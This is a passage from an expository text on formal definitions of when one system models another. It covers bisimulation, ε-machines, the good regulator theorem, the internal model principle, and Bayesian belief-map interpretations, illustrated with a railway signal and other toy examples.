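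Each round adds one observation. The first partition separates phases that differ in their present colour, and the second also separates those that differ in their next colour. A system with *n* states allows at most *n* − 1 splits, so the procedure must end. It never separates bisimilar states, so the final blocks are as large as possible. *Operational methods in semantics* calls the largest bisimulation a greatest fixed point. In a finite system, one can reach it by starting with too many pairs and removing those that fail the bisimulation condition until none do. An algorithm by Paige and Tarjan is fast enough for large systems, since its running time grows as *m* log *n* for *m* transitions.

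### Chance and rewards

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou (1991) extended bisimulation to systems whose steps have probabilities. Their version applies the lumpability condition to each action separately. If the only output is "working" or "broken", the pump's two faults are bisimilar in this sense as long as the chance of repair is the same from both. If the chances differ, the first round of refinement separates the faults.

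Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) adapted bisimulation to Markov decision processes by also requiring that states in one block earn the same reward for each action. This is stricter than the homomorphisms of Ravindran and Barto, because each action must correspond to itself, so east cannot be matched with north. On the ten-by-ten grid with a reward in the north-east corner, merging mirror images left 55 states, but bisimulation keeps all 100 cells separate because any two differ in how many steps east or north the robot needs to reach the corner. Some researchers relax both definitions by measuring distances between states.

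### Models built from histories

All these definitions start from two given systems, or from one system whose states are already known. One can also construct a model from behaviour alone. John Myhill and Anil Nerode did this for languages, which are sets of strings. Two strings are equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn them into strings of the language. A finite automaton can recognise the language if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such deterministic automaton has one state for each class.

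Suppose an observer records the signal's colours without knowing what produces them, and let the language consist of every sequence she could record. She needs two looks to identify the phase, so her possible histories fall into seven classes: one for no looks, two for a single look and four for the known phases. Impossible histories, such as three reds in a row, form an eighth. The machine whose states are these classes cycles through four of them after two looks, so she has recovered the phases from the colours. Watching the eight-notch wheel would have given her the same machine, and she could not detect the extra notches from her records.

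Computational mechanics, a field that studies how processes store and use information, extends this method to random processes. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all futures:

*x* ~ *x′* exactly when Pr(future | *x*) = Pr(future | *x′*).

The classes are the causal states of the process. Baltieri and colleagues explain in their work on world models of environment, agent and joint systems that the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole past does, and that any other summary that predicts equally well must make at least the same distinctions. The present causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, even though the symbol is random. The resulting machine, the ε-machine, is unique.

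A process with a simple mechanism can still have a very large ε-machine, because causal states describe what an observer has to keep track of. One example is the version of the pump in which repair is more likely from fault C than from fault B, when the manager sees only whether the pump works. The longer the pump has been broken, the higher its chance of repair, which approaches about 0.33 but never reaches it. Each length of breakdown therefore gives a different prediction and needs its own causal state. The pump has three internal states, but the manager needs infinitely many causal states to predict it perfectly.

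### The smallest model and the smallest predictive model

For systems with inputs, two histories of actions and outputs are equivalent if they give the same predictions for every sequence of future actions. The machine whose states are these classes of equivalent histories is called an ε-transducer. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies ε-transducers to the design of simulated worlds for testing AI agents before deployment. The simulation has to reproduce only the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. If it does so exactly, the agent cannot detect the difference, however capable it is. Many sets of hidden states can produce the same probabilities, so the designer can choose among them.

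Merging bisimilar states makes a simulation smaller without changing what the agent can observe, but the result may not be the smallest simulation possible. For example, a broken signal might show red or green with equal probability when someone switches it on, then keep that colour forever. A natural model has three states: start, stuck on red and stuck on green. No two of these are bisimilar, but the designer can remove the start state by starting the simulation in one of the other two, chosen at random with equal probability. Merging can't achieve this reduction because it only combines states that behave identically, and the start state behaves like a mixture of the other two.

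Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary model. Designers can always reach a minimum if they allow negative "probabilities", but then they cannot sample the sequence of hidden states, and the states become very hard to interpret. Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. A designer may also want to run a simulation backwards to find out what led to an accident. This is always possible for models without actions, but only for some models with actions.

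In the two-state model of the broken signal, the state fixes the colour before anyone has seen it. Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its state contains no information about the future beyond what the past provides. They prove that merging bisimilar states in any predictive model yields the ε-transducer, which is therefore the smallest predictive model. For the broken signal, it has three states, corresponding to having seen nothing, red or green. A designer outside the simulation can use the two-state model, but an agent that has to work out the state from its own history cannot, because at the start that history does not show how the coin fell. A definition meant for models inside agents therefore cannot simply select the smallest machine with the right behaviour.

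### Environment, agent and joint system

Baltieri and colleagues group histories in this way for the environment, the agent and the coupled pair. Their example is the hidden bit that one action tosses and the other holds fixed. The controller always holds once after a toss. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before tossing again.

| Model | Number of states | What it predicts | What it cannot predict |
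|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | infinite | readings after any sequence of actions | which actions the controller will take |
| Agent | 3 | actions after any sequence of readings | how likely those readings are |
| Joint | 5 | the actions and readings that the pair actually produces | the effect of actions that the controller never takes |

If the readings are wrong one time in ten, the five joint states are as follows. In one, the controller is about to toss. In two others, it is about to hold for the first time, and the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the last reading. In the remaining two, it is about to hold again, and the probability is about 0.99 or 0.5. The agent model merges the two states in each pair because the controller's next action does not depend on the probability.

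The joint model in this example can't be built by combining the other two, because it has five states, while one of the others has three and the other has infinitely many. Baltieri and colleagues find a closer connection when they restrict the environment model to actions that the controller might take at each point. Given any other action, the restricted model returns a failure symbol and stays in a failure state from then on. They prove that merging states of the joint model where possible, and adding the failure state, always gives this restricted model. In the example, no states can be merged, so the restricted model has six states.

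The six-state model and the infinite one differ only in what would happen if the controller did something this controller never does, such as holding the bit ten times in a row. Records of this controller and this bit interacting are enough to construct the six-state model but not the infinite one.

None of these constructions requires the model to be part of an agent. A signal in another town that keeps the same timetable is bisimilar to the one in the yard, even if nothing connects them. The notched wheel in the box is bisimilar to the yard's signal in the same sense. Anyone who claims the box contains a model must also specify which part is the model, how the camera keeps it in step with the signal, and how it affects the lamp.

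## The claim that every good controller must be a model

All three boxes in the railway yard show the right colour at every step, although only one contains a wheel. This suggests that a device can do its job perfectly without a model of its target, at least if someone has worked out the answers beforehand. Yet several theorems are usually read as proving that any sufficiently good controller must be, or must contain, a model of what it controls. The mathematics supports much less than this, though how much less depends on the theorem. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite these results as proof or strong evidence that good control requires an internal model. One group of psychologists cites the oldest theorem to support the view that brains simulate possible futures.

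### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system *S*, a regulator *R* and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. *S* covers the flight of the bird and the workings of the gun, *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They count a regulator as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure variation by entropy:

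*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the probability spreads more evenly over the possible outcomes. One advantage is that it applies even when people can only sort outcomes into categories, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But it doesn't depend on which outcome is constant, so by this measure a hunter who always misses is as good a regulator as one who always hits. Thobani, following a reviewer's suggestion, thinks Conant and Ashby may have regarded keeping the outcome within a narrow range as the hard part, and the location of that range as more a matter of choice.

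Suppose a signaller in the yard has to send each arriving wagon to siding *a* or siding *b*. Coal wagons belong on *a* and grain wagons on *b*, while empty wagons can go on either. The outcome is 0 if the wagon can stay where it was sent, and 1 if someone has to move it again.

| State of *S* | Outcome if *R* = *a* | Outcome if *R* = *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (coal) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (grain) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (empty) | 0 | 0 |

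If the three kinds are equally common and the signaller sends everything to *a*, one wagon in three is in the wrong place and the entropy is about 0.92 bits. The entropy is zero only if he sends all the coal to *a* and all the grain to *b*. He can send the empty wagons to either, even by tossing a coin for each.

Conant and Ashby's proof has three steps:

1. Hold the probabilities of the system's states fixed. A regulator then amounts to a set of probabilities *p*(*r* | *s*), which give how often it takes each action in each state. Together with the probabilities of the states, these determine *H*(*Z*). The best regulators are those with the lowest value.
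2. Suppose that in some state a best regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. Moving a little probability towards the action with the commoner outcome makes the outcomes more unequal and so lowers the entropy. But no regulator has a lower entropy than a best one, so this cannot happen. All the actions that a best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome.
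3. For each state, pick one of these actions and always take it. The outcomes stay the same, so the new regulator is also among the best, and its action is a function *h* of the system's state.

In the yard, the second step rules out a signaller who sends one coal wagon in ten to siding *b*. The third step replaces the coin toss for empty wagons with a fixed choice, such as *h*(1) = *a*, *h*(2) = *b* and *h*(3) = *a*.

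### What the proof leaves out

Conant and Ashby showed that at least one of the best regulators acts as a function of the system's state. They claim in their title that every good regulator must be a model of its system, and in their abstract that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with its system.

The signaller who tosses a coin for the empty wagons is a counterexample to the claim that every good controller must be a model, since he never makes a mistake and his action is not a function of the wagon. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex". Thobani doubts that randomness always makes a regulator more complex from a designer's point of view, because a regulator without noise may be harder to build than one with some.

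The word "isomorphic" is also too strong. The function *h* above assigns the same action to coal wagons and empty ones, and in other problems the best action may be the same in every state. The function also does not involve time. A homomorphism has to commute with the updates of two systems, whereas *h* only connects the present state with the present action. A signaller can therefore satisfy the theorem without knowing which wagon is coming next. Conant and Ashby review several definitions of isomorphism, including one for machines with inputs that does involve updates, and concede that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true. They still conclude that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator, although the proof does not deal with learning.

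Wentworth (2021) raises another objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but they prove the theorem for one that has direct access to the system's state. With that access, a device that only copies its input to its output can count as a model.

Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator some data *X* instead of the state itself. If *X* determines the state, the proof still works and the result has more content. Suppose the signaller sees only a label with a serial number and a code for the load. The simplest optimal signaller acts on the load code and ignores the serial number, so he behaves as if he had first worked out what was in the wagon. But he could behave the same way without working that out, by using a long table that pairs each label with a siding.

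If the data leave the state uncertain, a natural replacement for the state is the posterior *P*(*S* | *X*), the probability distribution over states given the data. Wentworth proves a version of the theorem for regulators that maximise expected utility. Two values of *X* with the same posterior give the regulator the same decision problem, so a regulator without unnecessary variation takes the same action for both.

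He was not sure whether this also held for entropy, because with entropy the best place for the coal depends on where the grain goes, whereas with utility the signaller can decide each separately. If no empty wagons ever came, a signaller who sent all the coal to *b* and all the grain to *a* would always get outcome 1, and so would also reach zero entropy.

Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves the entropy version. Suppose that for some observation a regulator takes action *r*₁ with probability *q* and *r*₂ otherwise, and leave the rest of its policy unchanged. The outcomes then have the distribution

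*q* · *A* + (1 − *q*) · *B*,

where *A* is the distribution that would result from always taking *r*₁ for that observation, and *B* the one from always taking *r*₂. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, and more than the average if the parts differ. So if *A* and *B* differ, always taking one of the two actions gives a lower entropy than mixing them. A best regulator randomises only when it makes no difference to the distribution of outcomes. The same argument covers two observations with the same posterior, because a regulator that responds to them differently might as well be tossing a coin.

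Harwood stresses that his theorem, like the original and Wentworth's first repairs, concerns behaviour and not internal structure. In the discussion below his post, a reader objected that an ordinary thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything and falls outside the theorem. The theorem's regulator never observes the outcome, and the theorem does not include time. Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model and that he is not trying to build better thermostats. He thinks low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, even when it is not sufficient.

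### Data first, task later

Wentworth's main repair does constrain what is inside the regulator. The regulator gets some data, stores part of the information in a memory *M*, and only then learns which task it has to perform. He argues that under certain conditions *M* must be equivalent to the posterior.

Suppose an inspector at the gate examines each wagon and sends a note to the signaller, who cannot see the wagon and learns how to sort it only from an order that arrives after the note. If the order is always the one in the table above, the note can just say "*a*" or "*b*". But if the order may instead be to put all loaded wagons on *a* and all empty ones on *b*, two possible notes are no longer enough, because the signaller needs a different plan for each of the three kinds of wagon.

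If mud obscures the labels, the inspector might be 70 per cent sure that one wagon contains coal and 90 per cent sure that another does, with grain as the only alternative. Under the original order both should go to *a*, so the note need not distinguish them. Another order might let the signaller have a wagon checked for a penalty of 1, with a penalty of 5 for sending a wagon to the wrong siding. Without a check, the expected penalty is 1.5 for the first wagon and 0.5 for the second, so he should have only the first one checked. To allow for this order, the note has to distinguish the two degrees of confidence.

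The general argument works in the same way. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the same plan is best for every possible task, so a memory that holds no more than it needs will not separate them. If they give different posteriors, and the range of tasks is rich enough, at least one task has different best actions for the two, so the memory must separate them. The possible contents of *M* therefore correspond one to one with the possible posteriors, though the encoding can be anything. Wentworth gives four conditions:

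- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- For any two different posteriors, some task that might come up has different best actions.

The third condition matters as much as the fourth. An inspector with no limit on the length of his notes could send a photograph of every wagon, and the signaller would do equally well. The photographs would contain all the information needed to compute the posterior, along with much that isn't needed, but someone would still have to compute it. Brains and machines are plausibly under pressure to save storage, but few of them are likely to store the exact minimum.

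This is the same way of grouping that produced causal states. However, the stored posterior represents the wagon's present state and contains no information about how wagons change, so it still falls short of a model of a system in motion.

### Controllers that respond to errors

Conant and Ashby call regulation by error, the kind a thermostat performs, inferior because an error must occur before the regulator can respond, so some variation always remains. They give the example of a cow, whose brain can raise heat production in her muscles and liver when her blood cools. But when icy air blows on her, her blood temperature rises without falling first, because her skin registers the cold before it reaches her blood. The internal model principle is about regulators that respond to error. It describes what the controller must be like if the error shrinks to zero in the long run.

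Suppose a heater has to keep a room at a target temperature while the room loses heat at a constant rate *d* = 8. Let *c* be the heater's setting and, in suitable units, let the error be *y* = *c* − *d*. If the setting is proportional to the present error, so that *c* = −*ky*, then *y* = −*d*/(1 + *k*). The error is −2 for *k* = 3 and −1 for *k* = 7. Increasing *k* makes the error smaller but never zero, because with no error the heater would be off.

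An integrating controller adds a correction to its previous setting:

*c*(next) = *c* − *y*/2.

If the setting starts at 0, it moves to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8, while the error goes from −8 to −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, approaching zero. Once the error is zero, the controller follows the rule *c*(next) = *c*. The heat loss follows the rule *d*(next) = *d*. The controller then changes in the same way as the disturbance, which here means that neither changes.

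If someone opens a window and the loss rises to 12, the integrating controller raises the setting to 12. If the heater ages and gives half as much heat per unit, so that *y* = *c*/2 − *d*, the controller raises the setting to 16 when the loss is 8. The error disappears in both cases, whereas a heater fixed at 8 would be left with an error of −4 in either case. But if the loss grows by 1 at every step, the integrating controller falls behind, and its error settles at −2. To remove this error, the controller has to store a second number, the rate of growth, and add it at every step even when there is no error. To remove the error when the loss rises and falls once a day, it needs an internal oscillation with the same period.

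B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham published the internal model principle for linear systems in 1976. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), Wonham restated it using only sets and functions and divided it into two claims. The first is that a controller that uses error feedback and regulates perfectly must contain an internal model of whatever generates the signals it has to follow or counteract. The second is that perfect regulation that survives changes in the system's parameters requires both error feedback and an internal model.

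### The four assumptions

In their work on the internal model principle, Baltieri and colleagues set out what the first claim requires. Control theorists call the thing a controller acts on the "plant", which here is the room.

1. The environment updates by itself. The plant's next state depends on the plant, the environment and the controller, and the controller's next state depends on the controller and the plant.
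2. From any starting state, the whole system eventually enters a set of states that are all on target, and it stays there.
3. Within this set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, so it runs without input.
4. Within this set, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

The first three assumptions imply that the controller, as it runs within this set, is a model of the whole regulated system, meaning that there is a surjective map from the whole system to the controller that commutes with the updates. The whole system includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself, and the map takes each state of the whole to its controller part.

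The proof is short and relies mainly on the third assumption. The map commutes because the controller part of the next state is, by definition, the controller's next state. The third assumption also removes the input that kept the thermostat from being a model of itself and its room. The proof uses good performance only through the second assumption, which fixes the states under consideration. By the same argument, a clock on the wall would also count as a model, because the theorem does not exclude trivial models. Baltieri and colleagues add that the map belongs to an outside description of the two systems and need not correspond to any mechanism in the controller.

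Error feedback motivates the third assumption. A controller that receives only the error gets no input while the error is zero, so whatever it does then must come from its own state. Baltieri and colleagues nevertheless call the assumption quite strong. If there is noise and the target allows some margin, a controller has to keep reacting to stay within that margin. For example, a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 21 degrees in changeable weather is on target the whole time but still depends on its sensor.

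With the fourth assumption, the controller also becomes a model of the environment alone, which is the classical conclusion. Each state of the environment determines a state of the whole, and this in turn determines a state of the controller. The heater qualifies. When the error is zero, a loss of 8 occurs only with a setting of 8, and a loss of 12 only with a setting of 12. (Strictly, the halving error never quite reaches zero, but a heater that corrected by the full error would reach it in finitely many steps.)

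Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to motivate in practice, and they do not think a definition of "model" needs it. Suppose the heater's maker adds a clock to the controller that has no effect on the heat. The room stays exactly as warm, but a loss of 8 can now occur with any clock reading, so the environment no longer determines the controller's state. The controller still models the whole system but no longer models the environment. An animal has rhythms and memories of its own, so its environment is unlikely to determine its state either.

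Control engineers, however, have a reason to accept a similar condition, which Wonham calls internal stability. In a stable linear loop, the effects of the starting state die away and only the response to the environment remains. Wonham compares the environment to an orchestra and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". Engineers already aim for this stability, so the condition adds little to what they require of their systems.

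### Faithful copies and robustness

A map from the environment to the controller could still send many environmental states to the same controller state. Wonham excludes this with a condition called detectability, which requires that, if regulation is perfect, different environmental states eventually lead to different controller states. The map is then one to one. If two environmental states occurred with the same controller state, the controller, which runs without input, would go through the same sequence of states in both cases, and detectability rules this out. Wonham notes that one can drop the condition by replacing the environment with a coarser version that keeps only the differences that affect the controller. For example, if the colour of the sky never affects the heater, the theorem does not imply that the heater's controller models that colour.

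For his second claim, Wonham derives the controller's lack of input instead of assuming it. He considers many variants of the environment and the plant, with the controller unchanged, and requires perfect regulation in all of them. In his set-up, these variations do not affect the controller's next state. He then assumes that they are rich enough to take the environment and the plant through all of their possible states. Under these conditions, the controller's next state can depend only on its present one, because the states of the environment and the plant make no difference to it.

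This is probably the best argument that the principle is about good control and does not merely rest on a convenient definition. The robustness is limited, though, because, as Wonham points out, a small variation only moves the environment onto another trajectory with the same dynamics. The heater can handle a loss of 12 instead of 8, but this robustness does not cover a loss that starts to rise.

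Wonham also calls the environment a "convenient fiction", a phrase that Baltieri and colleagues take from his earlier work. The environment need not be any particular thing outside the controller, because its role is to specify the class of disturbances that a design has to handle. This is useful to an engineer, who knows that to remove a daily fluctuation completely, and to keep removing it as the equipment ages, the controller must be able to produce a daily fluctuation by itself. It is less useful to a biologist who wants to know what a brain represents, because she cannot consult the specification.

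### The putter and the spring

Thobani objects that the theorems define "model" so loosely that their conclusions hold even for systems without any model. His example for Conant and Ashby's theorem is a golfer on sloping ground. The slope takes the ball into the hole wherever the hole is and whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, and no regulator could do better. That angle is a function of the hole's position only because a constant is a function of any variable, so it gives no information about where the hole is.

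Detectability prevents this in Wonham's version, where a constant controller can match only a constant environment. Thobani therefore uses a different example, a bicycle with a suspension spring on bumpy ground. The environment is the height of the ground under the front wheel and the next change in that height. The plant is the frame, the controller is the spring, and regulation is perfect whenever the bicycle is level. Each change in the ground's height is half the previous one, until a change falls below 0.1, after which the ground stays flat. For example, ground that starts at a height of 10 and first rises by 0.4 goes on to 10.4, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.75, and stays there.

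The length of the spring is a one-to-one function of the height of the ground, so when the height changes according to a rule, the length changes according to a matching rule. When the ground is flat, the force on the spring is constant, which Thobani counts as an error signal of zero. He argues that all of Wonham's assumptions hold, but that the spring is still not a model of the ground. The spring doesn't use its length to predict anything. A rider couldn't use it to predict how the ground will change either, because it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pressing on it.

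The example relies on a broad idea of regulation. The bicycle becomes level because the ground becomes flat, and it would do so even with a rigid fork. But this is also a criticism of the theorem, since none of its assumptions requires the controller to contribute to the result.

On flat ground, the spring has the same formal relation to the height as the integrating controller has to the heat loss. In both cases a constant state matches a constant state. They differ once someone breaks the connection. If someone cuts off the heater's error signal so that it reads zero, the setting stays at 8, which is still right as long as the heat loss stays the same. If someone lifts the bicycle, the spring extends. One could therefore amend the principle to require that the environment has no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani agrees that this would exclude the spring,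 but points out that people who cite the principle would then have to check whether brains meet the stricter condition.

He also argues that the amendment is not enough. His example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. Radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock, so one can work out the height of every later wave from the rock's position and the time. If the rock's states are grouped suitably, they change in step with the waves and the rock meets the criteria for a model, although nothing affects it after the first wave. How freely states may be grouped is a problem for mappings of all kinds.

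### Following the target and running alone

The rock meets the criteria in the theorem's conclusion but not all of Wonham's assumptions. His stability condition requires the system to settle into matching states wherever it starts. If someone moved the rock from the beach to the seabed, it would be out of step with the waves and would stay that way. The signal in another town that keeps the same timetable as the one in the yard also fails, because if it starts one phase late, it stays one phase late. The theorem's assumptions are therefore harder to satisfy by accident than the definition of "model" in its conclusion.

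This suggests two tests, one for whether a device follows a change in its target and one for whether it still matches the target after someone cuts the connection between them.

| Device | Follows a change in the target | Keeps in step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating heater | yes, through the error | yes, while the loss is constant |
| Bicycle spring | yes, immediately | no |
| Signal in another town | no | yes |
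| Notched wheel with a camera | yes, at the next clear view | yes |

The spring and the distant signal each fail one of the two tests, which seems to explain much of the reluctance to call them models. The heater and the wheel pass both. Thobani thinks a model may also need to be able to run without outside influence, perhaps in a weak sense, but he does not regard this as the central requirement.

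Thobani's central requirement is that a model be used. He suggests that in a genuine model, some variables serve an agent as predictions about variables in the target, and the agent can exploit the connection to succeed at a task. Whether something is a model then depends partly on who or what uses it. For example, a rider who consults a trail map is using a model, but the map guides no one while it sits in a drawer. On this view, a mapping alone is never sufficient, because mappings are too easy to find. Thobani expects opposition from enactivists, who hold that an organism's model of its environment consists in its dynamics and actions and need not represent anything. He replies that they would then need another way to keep their notion of a model from becoming trivial.

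The requirement works well for the notched wheel, whose position determines the colour of the lamp while a wagon is in the way. It is harder to apply to the heater. The heater's setting equals the heat loss, and the error disappears only because of this match, so the match explains the heater's success. But the same number is both the supposed estimate of the loss and the response to it, and no separate part of the heater uses it as a prediction. Someone who requires a separate user will therefore deny that the integrator contains a model, even though it is the standard example of the internal model principle, while someone who requires only that the match explain the success will accept that it does. Thobani's wording allows both answers, and he presents it as a first suggestion.

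Even with a better definition, the principle would cover only part of what people expect from a model inside an agent. The theorem concerns the states that the system reaches once everything is on target, and does not describe how a controller represents situations from which it still has to recover. A person lost in a town, for example, needs a model of the streets she is in as well as of her destination. The theorem also divides states into good and bad, with no degrees in between, and assumes that the environment is deterministic. If the heat loss goes up or down by 1 at random at each step, no controller can predict the next change from past errors, so none can hold the error at zero and the theorem does not apply.

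Conant and Ashby's theorem and its repairs allow for chance but leave out how the system changes over time. An account of the box in the yard needs both, because a wagon may block the view at any moment. During a long blockage, it may be right to say that the wheel's position is probably correct, but the theorems don't define what that means for a controller whose state changes from step to step.

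## A model as beliefs that an observer can attribute to the system

Suppose someone switches on a box in the railway yard just as the signal reaches phase 1. The camera has not seen anything yet, so the phase could be any of the four. If she had switched the box on one step earlier, the camera would have seen one red, leaving two possible phases. If she had switched it on two steps earlier, the camera would have seen green and then red, leaving only one. A box that makes good use of its camera should be in a different state in each case, although the signal is in phase 1 in all three. No homomorphism from the signal to the box allows this, because a homomorphism sends each phase to a single state of the box.

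When an agent cannot fully observe its environment, its state depends on what it has seen so far, so one state of the environment can occur with many states of the agent. An observer can avoid this problem by reversing the map, starting from the agent's state and asking what someone with the same information would know about the environment. The answer is usually a set of possible states or a probability distribution over them. On this view, a system has a model if an observer can assign such beliefs to its states and the beliefs change as they should whenever a signal arrives. In engineering, "filtering" means estimating a changing hidden quantity from a stream of observations.

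### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a definition based on probabilities. They begin with a machine, which has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule, possibly a random one, for the next state. The observer then supplies two further things:

- A model *κ* of a hidden process. For each hidden state *h*, *κ*(*h′*, *s* | *h*) is the probability that the process moves to *h′* and sends the input *s*.
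- An interpretation map *ψ*, which assigns to each machine state *y* a distribution *ψ*(*h* | *y*) over the hidden states.

Suppose the machine is in state *y*, receives *s* and moves to *y′*. The consistency equation requires that, for every *h′*,

*ψ*(*h′* | *y′*) = Σ *κ*(*h′*, *s* | *h*) *ψ*(*h* | *y*) / Σ *κ*(*h″*, *s* | *h*) *ψ*(*h* | *y*),

where the upper sum runs over *h* and the lower one over both *h* and *h″*. The numerator is the probability, according to the old belief, that the process moves to *h′* and sends *s*. The denominator is the total probability of *s*. The right-hand side is therefore the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes, and the equation says that the square of machine states and beliefs commutes.

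One of their examples is a machine that counts coin tosses. Its state is a pair of numbers (*i*, *j*). Suppose it starts at (1, 1), and each head adds one to *i* and each tail adds one to *j*. An observer can read the state as a belief about the coin's bias *h*, the probability of heads, with a density proportional to

*h*ⁱ⁻¹ (1 − *h*)ʲ⁻¹.

At (1, 1) the density is flat, so all biases are equally likely. When a head comes up, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by *h* and rescales it, which gives a density proportional to *h*ⁱ(1 − *h*)ʲ⁻¹. The map assigns this same density to (*i* + 1, *j*), so adding one to a counter has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule, although the machine never multiplies densities. Statisticians call a family of distributions with this property a conjugate prior, and they use such families because they only have to update a few numbers. After three heads and a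 tail, the machine is in state (4, 2), and the expected bias is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The same counter has other interpretations. The observer could instead take the hidden process to be a coin whose bias is either 0.75 or 0.25. Starting from even odds, each head triples the odds of the higher bias and each tail divides them by three, so after three heads and a tail the odds are 9 to 1. These odds depend only on the difference between the counts, so the state (4, 2) determines this belief too. The chance of another head is about 0.67 under the first interpretation and 0.70 under the second. Both interpretations satisfy the consistency equation, and the workings of the counter give no reason to prefer either. Virgo and colleagues allow that the choice might depend on facts outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions or what evolution selected it for.

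The equation also does not require the beliefs to be correct. If someone connects the counter to the railway signal, with red as heads and green as tails, the counts stay close together, and on the first interpretation the belief settles more and more firmly on a bias of one half. A person watching the lights could predict every colour after two looks. The counter's updates still follow Bayes' rule, but the model that the observer attributes to it treats the inputs as independent tosses, so the belief can never reflect the pattern. One of the main attractions of this approach is that a system can update its beliefs consistently and still have a wrong model of its environment, whereas a homomorphism that fails to commute is not a model at all.

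The equation is still restrictive. Suppose vibration can knock the notched wheel from any notch to any other, with a chance of one in a million at each step, whatever the camera shows. The present notch and the input must determine the next belief. Since the wheel might land on any notch, every notch must carry that same belief. The only consistent interpretations are then trivial ones, in which the wheel's position makes no difference. Virgo and colleagues prove this for all finite machines in which every transition is possible under every input, however small the probabilities. This is a serious limitation, since few physical devices are free of such accidents. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate inference, but they do not supply one.

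### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

The 2025 paper by Virgo and colleagues on embodied agents uses sets instead of probabilities. The agent has the readout *r* and the update *u* described at the start. The observer attributes to it a model, which is a second environment with states *Z* and a function *f* that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a sensor value. This environment may or may not be the agent's real one. A belief map *ψ* assigns to each state of the agent the set of states in *Z* that the observer takes the agent to consider possible.

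To find the right condition on *ψ*, imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in some state in the set *B*. She takes action *a* and receives the sensor value *s*. She can rule out every state in *B* that would have sent a different value, and move the others forward by one step. This leaves her with

update(*B*, *a*, *s*) = {*z′* : (*z′*, *s*) = *f*(*z*, *a*) for some *z* in *B*}.

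She may then forget some of what she has learned, which means adopting a larger set. A belief map is consistent if the agent's states follow the same pattern, that is, if

update(*ψ*(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*) ⊆ *ψ*(*u*(*x*, *s*))

for every state *x* and every sensor value *s*.

The railway signal makes a good test. At each step it shows the colour of its present phase and then advances. An observer who begins with no idea of the phase, and never forgets, needs seven belief states:

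| Possible phases | After seeing red | After seeing green |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | cannot happen |
| 1 | 2 | cannot happen |
| 2 | cannot happen | 3 |
| 3 | cannot happen | 0 |

After two observations she is certain of the phase, and her belief then changes in step with the signal. The last four rows exactly copy the signal's cycle. A homomorphism describes only this final part, but the belief map also describes how she becomes certain. The seven states match the seven classes of possible histories found earlier.

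If a wagon blocks the view, she moves every candidate forward by one phase without ruling any out. Allowing for this adds two belief states, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, for a total of nine. (Strictly, the model must also include the coming and going of the wagons, about which she never knows anything.) This provides the treatment of uncertainty over time that an account of the box needed, though it cannot represent one phase as more likely than another.

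The notched wheel has only four positions. The natural belief map sends each notch to a single phase, so on this interpretation the wheel is always certain, even when it has just been switched on and is wrong. Suppose it stands at notch 0 and the camera reports green. Phase 0 is red, so no candidate survives and the update is the empty set. The condition then holds whatever the wheel does next, because the empty set is contained in every set. Virgo and colleagues had already encountered such inputs in 2021 and called them "subjectively impossible". These inputs matter most for the wheel because they show that it needs correcting, but the definition does not distinguish a wheel that jumps to the right notch from one that jumps to a random notch. Virgo and colleagues mention possible remedies, such as also requiring the new belief to make sense even after an impossible input, but leave them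 for later work.

### From regulation to belief

The main result of the 2025 paper connects belief maps with regulation. Conant and Ashby judged a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes, whereas Virgo and colleagues use a good set *G* of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a state of the agent and *y* a state of the environment. For a thermostat, *G* might contain every pair in which the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. For an animal that regulates its own body temperature, *G* restricts only *x*.

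A set of pairs is forward-closed if the next pair is in the set whenever the present one is, so the system, once in it, can never leave. The agent is a good regulator if *G* has a non-empty, forward-closed subset *R*, called a regulating set. This standard is easy to meet. A wagon resting exactly on the crest of a hump stays there while the signaller sleeps, so the signaller counts as a good regulator of its position, even though the slightest push would send it rolling.

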